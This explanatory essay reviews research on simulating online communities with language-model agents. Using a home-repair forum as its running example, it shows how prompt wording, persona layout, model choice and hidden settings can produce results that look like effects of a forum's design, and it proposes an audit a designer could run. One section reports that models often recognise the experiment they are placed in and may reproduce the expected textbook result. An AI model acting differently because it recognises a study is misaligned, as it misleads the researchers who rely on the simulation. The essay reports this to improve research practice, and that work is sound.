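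Pagan and colleagues also found that base models wrote more convincingly than their aligned versions, and that a much larger model did no better than small ones. Switching to a base model is therefore an easy change to try, although base models follow instructions less reliably.

Basing personas on real people helps if the personas contain enough detail. Taday Morocho and colleagues used eight survey facts and found no clear benefit. In the study of 1,052 Americans, long interviews made the simulated people noticeably more accurate. The two studies used very different models, so the amount of detail may not be the only reason their results differ.

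Another possible remedy is to run different members on different models so that they don't all share the same habits, but its benefit is unproven. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used one model per group, so their results don't show how a mixed group would behave. Chirper.ai has used a pool of models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), but there was no single-model version for comparison, so the effect of the mixture is unknown.

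Mixing models can also produce the right amount of variation for the wrong reason. Suppose half the members run on a model whose opinions average −0.3 and the other half on one whose opinions average 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the whole group is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, about three times as large as within either half. The forum appears to have two camps, but a member's camp depends almost entirely on the model rather than the persona. The founder can check for this by swapping the models between members and rerunning the simulation. If the opinions change with the models, the camps aren't evidence about the forum's design.

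## How prompts and models can produce the result

The wording of a prompt or the habits of a model can produce a result that looks like an effect of the design, even when the simulated forum reads exactly like a real one. Suppose the founder of the home-repair forum wants to know whether experts will put newcomers off. She describes some of the personas as "a newcomer who is easily intimidated". In the simulation, these members ask one question, apologise for it and never return. Many real newcomers behave this way, so the threads are realistic. But the founder wrote the intimidation into the personas, so she would probably have seen this behaviour whatever the forum's rules were.

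To detect this mistake, the founder has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the personas, and see whether the result stays the same. Comparing the threads with real ones wouldn't expose it. If the result changes with the wording, the founder has learned very little about the design. Even a robust result can still be wrong about people, because every version of the simulation may share the same error.

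### An audit of 576 simulations

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They judged each study by six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Criterion | What a study has to do | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
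| Profile | Give simulated users different backgrounds, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let users respond to what other users do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Let users act repeatedly and remember earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Avoid instructions that steer users towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Keep the model from recognising the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

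In all, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 studies met all six. With six separate criteria, most studies will fail at least one. If meeting one criterion were unrelated to meeting another, the rates for the individual criteria would leave about 96% of studies failing at least one. Some failures also matter more than others. A study in which each user acts only once fails the memory criterion even if its users had nothing to remember. Failures of minimal control and unawareness are more troubling because the researchers may have supplied the result themselves.

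To test whether models are unaware of what an experiment is about, Zhou and colleagues gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each study and asked them to work out its purpose. The models got it right 65.2% of the time. A model that has read about an experiment many times may reproduce the textbook result. But this test measures only whether a model recognises an experiment when asked, so it doesn't establish whether the model would act on that knowledge otherwise.

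In a pilot with 39 papers and older models such as GPT-4o, the rate was 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That may be true, but the two rates come from different sets of papers as well as different models. Running the new models on the same 39 papers would be a fairer test.

The researchers also asked the six models whether each study's instructions steered users towards the expected behaviour. The models flagged 50.6% of the instructions overall, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. People also judged 33 of the simulations, and the models' average agreement with them was 0.49 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models often flagged ordinary personality traits, which people considered a normal part of a persona. The audit's result therefore depends on the choice of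 model, and the true share of steered studies could be well above or below half.

### Five experiments run again

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed. They picked experiments that had complete code and had failed on minimal control or unawareness, so the five can't show how many of the 576 results would change.

In one experiment, 30 simulated users discussed a false news story for 20 rounds. The original prompts included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. At the end, 56% of users believed the story with that instruction, compared with 33% without it. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, users became more sceptical in general, but a gap of 16 percentage points remained between the two conditions.

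The original researchers could reply that people really do have confirmation bias, so a realistic simulated user should have it too. That is fair, but it doesn't support the finding, because the researchers built the bias into the simulation and so can't claim to have discovered it. Zhou and colleagues accept instructions that give simulated users a certain trait when the question is how people with that trait behave together.

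In another experiment, 15 users played a game of telephone, passing on a message one after another. The original instructions asked them to do this "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the message changed faster. This matters to anyone simulating rumours, because people add such phrases to prompts without thinking. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between users without the phrase and users told to be as inaccurate as possible, but this doesn't prove that the two groups behave alike.

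The third experiment is the best evidence that recognition affects behaviour. In groups of three, simulated users repeatedly decided whether they liked one another. According to balance theory, which dates from the 1940s, such groups settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 61% of the groups were balanced. When the users had personalities and had to work out each other's relationships from conversation, 34% were balanced.

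Zhou and colleagues also added the changes step by step. Letting the users talk made hardly any difference. Adding personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and concealing the theory lowered it by 26 points. In the original version, users often cited balance theory in their reasoning before they chose. But the new version also measured relationships differently, using software to score the users' descriptions as positive or negative, so part of the drop may come from the scoring.

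In the original version of one of the other two experiments, a model answered a question, read how many others had chosen a different answer, and could then switch. In the new version, it had to gather the others' opinions from a conversation. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high in the original, which is roughly the difference between 40% and 30% of users switching. Zhou and colleagues consider the stated count a flaw because people don't usually learn each other's opinions from a tally, but users of a platform with visible votes do. A founder testing a vote counter should put the count in the prompt, since members would see it on the screen.

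In the last experiment, users joined a network one at a time and chose up to three members to befriend. The original prompt listed how many friends each member had. In the new version, newcomers chatted with every member and chose based on their impressions. In both versions, a few members collected far more friends than the rest. But the new version scales poorly. A network of 300 members takes 44,850 conversations to build, and one of 2,500, the original size, would take more than 3 million.

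Zhou and colleagues write that reported effects "often vanish or reverse" under their criteria, but these results don't support a claim that strong. Balanced relationships and belief in fake news both fell by about two-fifths, the telephone and majority effects changed in strength, and the network pattern remained. At least four of the five experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Newer models might follow a stray instruction more or less readily.

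### A paragraph or a list

Deleting an instruction from a prompt changes the information a model has about the user it plays. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompt's layout without changing its content.

The researchers used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players get three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets nothing. Both players had the same persona, a strategic person who wants as many points as possible. The researchers wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

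With GPT-5.2, players with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players with the paragraph. The gap was 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it was about 1 point, so someone who had tested only that model would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a fuller study from October by the same four researchers, also tested simulated players against opponents with fixed strategies. Against those opponents, switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when two simulated players faced each other. Interaction between simulated players also increased the effect with Claude and Gemini, but reduced it with DeepSeek.

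Interaction between players can widen a gap caused by the prompt's layout. Suppose a player defects without provocation in 1% of rounds when its prompt is a paragraph and 20% when it is a list (invented figures). Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player cooperates in 99% or 80% of rounds, a gap of 19 points. If two such players meet in a 10-round game, and both defect for the rest of the game after the first defection, they cooperate in about 91% of rounds with the paragraph and 22% with the list, a gap of 69 points. A quarrel on a forum can escalate in a similar way, so a founder who writes personas as sentences for one draft of the rules and as lists for the next could easily mistake the effect of the layout for an effect of the new rules.

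### Layout and echo chambers

Ye and colleagues' second case is closer to a social platform. They placed 100 simulated users in a fixed network, each with a short biography and an unchanging opinion on whether to regulate advanced AI. For 15 rounds, users saw posts from their direct contacts and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers measured how much of the interaction was between users on the same side.

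The share of interactions that stayed within one side depended on the starting network. It was 46% when contacts agreed least and 54% when they agreed slightly more. Ye and colleagues treat a share above 50% as a sign of an echo chamber. But by their other measure, users in all the networks interacted with their own side more than chance would predict, so whether the network with the least agreement counts as an echo chamber depends on the definition.

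They don't consider this sensitivity a fault, because the people someone knows should affect who they talk to. It only limits the claim to certain kinds of network. Sensitivity to a persona's layout is a fault, because the layout doesn't correspond to anything in a real community. In the October study, rewriting the personas from bullet points to prose changed the same-side share by 5 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The users still took the same kind of action 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55.1% of the time. Anyone who checked only the number of posts, replies and reposts would have missed the change.

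In the May study, showing users ten posts instead of five raised the same-side share by 2.6 points. The layout of the personas had about twice the effect of this design change, which a founder might want to test.

The two studies also got different results about which settings matter. In May, feed size affected the results with GPT-5.2, but the probability that a user was active in a given round didn't. In October, that probability affected the results and feed size didn't. Both studies came from the same team and used 30 runs per condition, so even a fairly careful test may not identify the settings that a result depends on.

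### Settings that hide an effect

A simulation can also miss an effect because of an overlooked setting. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, compared feeds chosen by recommendation algorithms with a chronological feed, mostly using the small model Qwen3.5-4B. At first, users were about equally active with every feed, but the software limited each active user to 12 actions per round, and users were always close to that limit. When the researchers raised it to 20, users took 16.9 actions per round with one of the algorithms and 15.6 with the chronological feed.

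Each feed had only ten posts, so 16 actions per round was unrealistically high. The researchers then prompted the simulated users to behave more realistically, and the strongest version of this prompt reduced activity to about two actions per round. As the prompts became stricter, the differences between the feeds shrank or disappeared. A founder could have reached a different conclusion about the feed at each of these three stages.

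Sarangi and colleagues recommend writing every choice into configuration files under four headings: the environment, the agents, the engine that decides who acts when, and the evaluation. Other researchers can then change one choice and leave the rest alone, though they point out that a clearly documented configuration can still be a bad one. The team used this approach to rebuild an earlier simulation of echo chambers. The main pattern reappeared with the original model, GPT-4o mini. When the team switched to Qwen3.5-4B, users' opinions still moved but no longer resembled those of their neighbours.

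In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) varied seven choices at random across 595 runs, including the model, the number of users and the shape of the network. The choice of model had the most influence overall. Agreement among users fell in 83% of runs with one model and in 36% with another. All four models were small, and the researchers had trained them further on social media posts, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

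Some choices had an effect only in combination with others. Showing users their own earlier survey answers kept agreement from falling with the model Qwen2.5, but made no difference with the model Minitaur. In populations of 1,024 or more, it also made users who changed their minds more likely to adopt the majority view, but it had no detectable effect in populations of 64 or 256. A test on a few dozen simulated users therefore can't always replace a larger one. Users who saw their answers also tended to talk only about the survey, so a founder who surveys simulated users should keep the questions out of those users' later prompts.

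### How much checking a claim needs

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations with language models. None included the analysis needed to show which settings its result depended on, and most relied on a single run. In 15 of the papers, the only validation was subjective, such as the researchers' own impressions or believability ratings from paid workers or another language model.

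Larooij and Törnberg also argue that researchers often validate aspects of a simulation that their results don't depend on. A study of feed algorithms might show that simulated posts resemble real ones in style, even though its result depends on how and when users react to one another. Their search for papers ended in March 2025, and the 2026 studies of layout and settings suggest that practice is improving, at least among researchers who study the method itself.

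Ye and colleagues propose more checking for stronger claims. They distinguish three levels, shown here with examples from the repair forum.

| Level | Example | What the audit has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Members might disguise adverts as answers | Whether the result depends on a single prompt, run or model |
| Mechanism | Adverts spread because members copy posts that get votes | Also how users are described, what they remember, how they interact, how the platform works and how researchers measure the outcome |
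| Policy | Hiding the votes will reduce adverts | The strictest standard, because readers may take the result as a prediction about real people |

The audit should also be stricter when the stakes are high or the simulation is open-ended. Researchers should decide in advance what they will vary and what would count as the same result, then report the size of every change. Ye and colleagues don't give a number of runs or models for any level, so researchers have to judge how many the strictest audit needs.

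A designer can move from one level of claim to another without noticing. Spotting a disguised advert in a simulated thread is exploratory, but concluding that the forum needs fewer moderators because a new rule reduced the simulated adverts is a policy claim, even if the forum has only 200 members.

### The case for simulating anyway

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, hold that the problems can be solved, and that simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies. (One of them is Michael Bernstein of Simile.)

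Some of the audit evidence supports them. Removing a single instruction corrected the fake-news experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the format of the record of earlier rounds made much less difference than the layout of the persona. Sensitivity is also not new, since survey answers depend on how the researcher words the questions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for their weaknesses and that simulation needs them too.

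Recognition is harder to deal with, because a more capable model will probably recognise more experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data shouldn't include experiments from later decades. That data wouldn't cover online forums either, so such a model would be little use to a platform designer. However, a repair forum with a draft rule about adverts is much less recognisable than a three-person test of balance theory.

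The best defence for designers is that they often claim less than scientists do. A scientist's claim that echo chambers arise from the structure of social networks is doubtful if the simulation produces them only when personas are written as bullet points. This matters less to a designer who is only looking for possible failures. If a simulated plumber disguises an advert when his persona is a list but not when it is a paragraph, the platform's rules still have a gap.

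### An audit a designer could run

Before generating anything to test her rule against advertising, the founder writes down what she will count and how large a drop would matter, say three threads in every 100. She also deletes any sentence in the prompts that describes the behaviour she is measuring, such as "members respect the rules", unless the simulation can't run without it.

She then generates two batches of threads under the old rules and a third with the new rule. The first two are the no-change comparison, because any difference between them comes from chance. She repeats this with personas written as sentences and as lists, and with two models from different developers. Five runs of 100 threads for each combination of batch, persona format and model, with new personas every time, add up to 60 runs. Software can count the adverts in the 6,000 threads, as long as she checks a sample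 herself.

The results might look like this (invented figures, showing the average number of threads with adverts per 100).

| Model and persona layout | Old rules | Old rules again | Rule against adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, sentences | 6.2 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Model A, list | 9.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Model B, sentences | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Model B, list | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

If adverts appear in about 6% of threads, chance alone will make two of these averages differ by about 1.2 on average, and by three or more about one time in 20. With Model A, the rule removes about four adverts per 100 threads in both layouts. The layout changes the number of adverts but not the effect of the rule, so the founder could use Model A to rank the two drafts but not to forecast how many adverts to expect. With Model B, the rule does nothing. She can't tell which model is more like her future members, so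 she can't conclude that the rule works.

If both models had shown a drop in adverts, she could add one more batch with a harmless new rule, such as asking members to give measurements in centimetres. If adverts fell just as much, the models would be reacting to a longer list of rules rather than to the ban on advertising. In a test of a feed, she should also shuffle the order of the posts in the prompt without changing their rank.

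A founder who can't do 60 runs should keep the second model and drop the second layout, because the choice of model affected results the most in the 595 runs by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues. She shouldn't cut the number of runs to one, because in the simulation of six changes to a social platform, one of the five runs of the unmodified platform looked about as good as the average run with a bridging feed.
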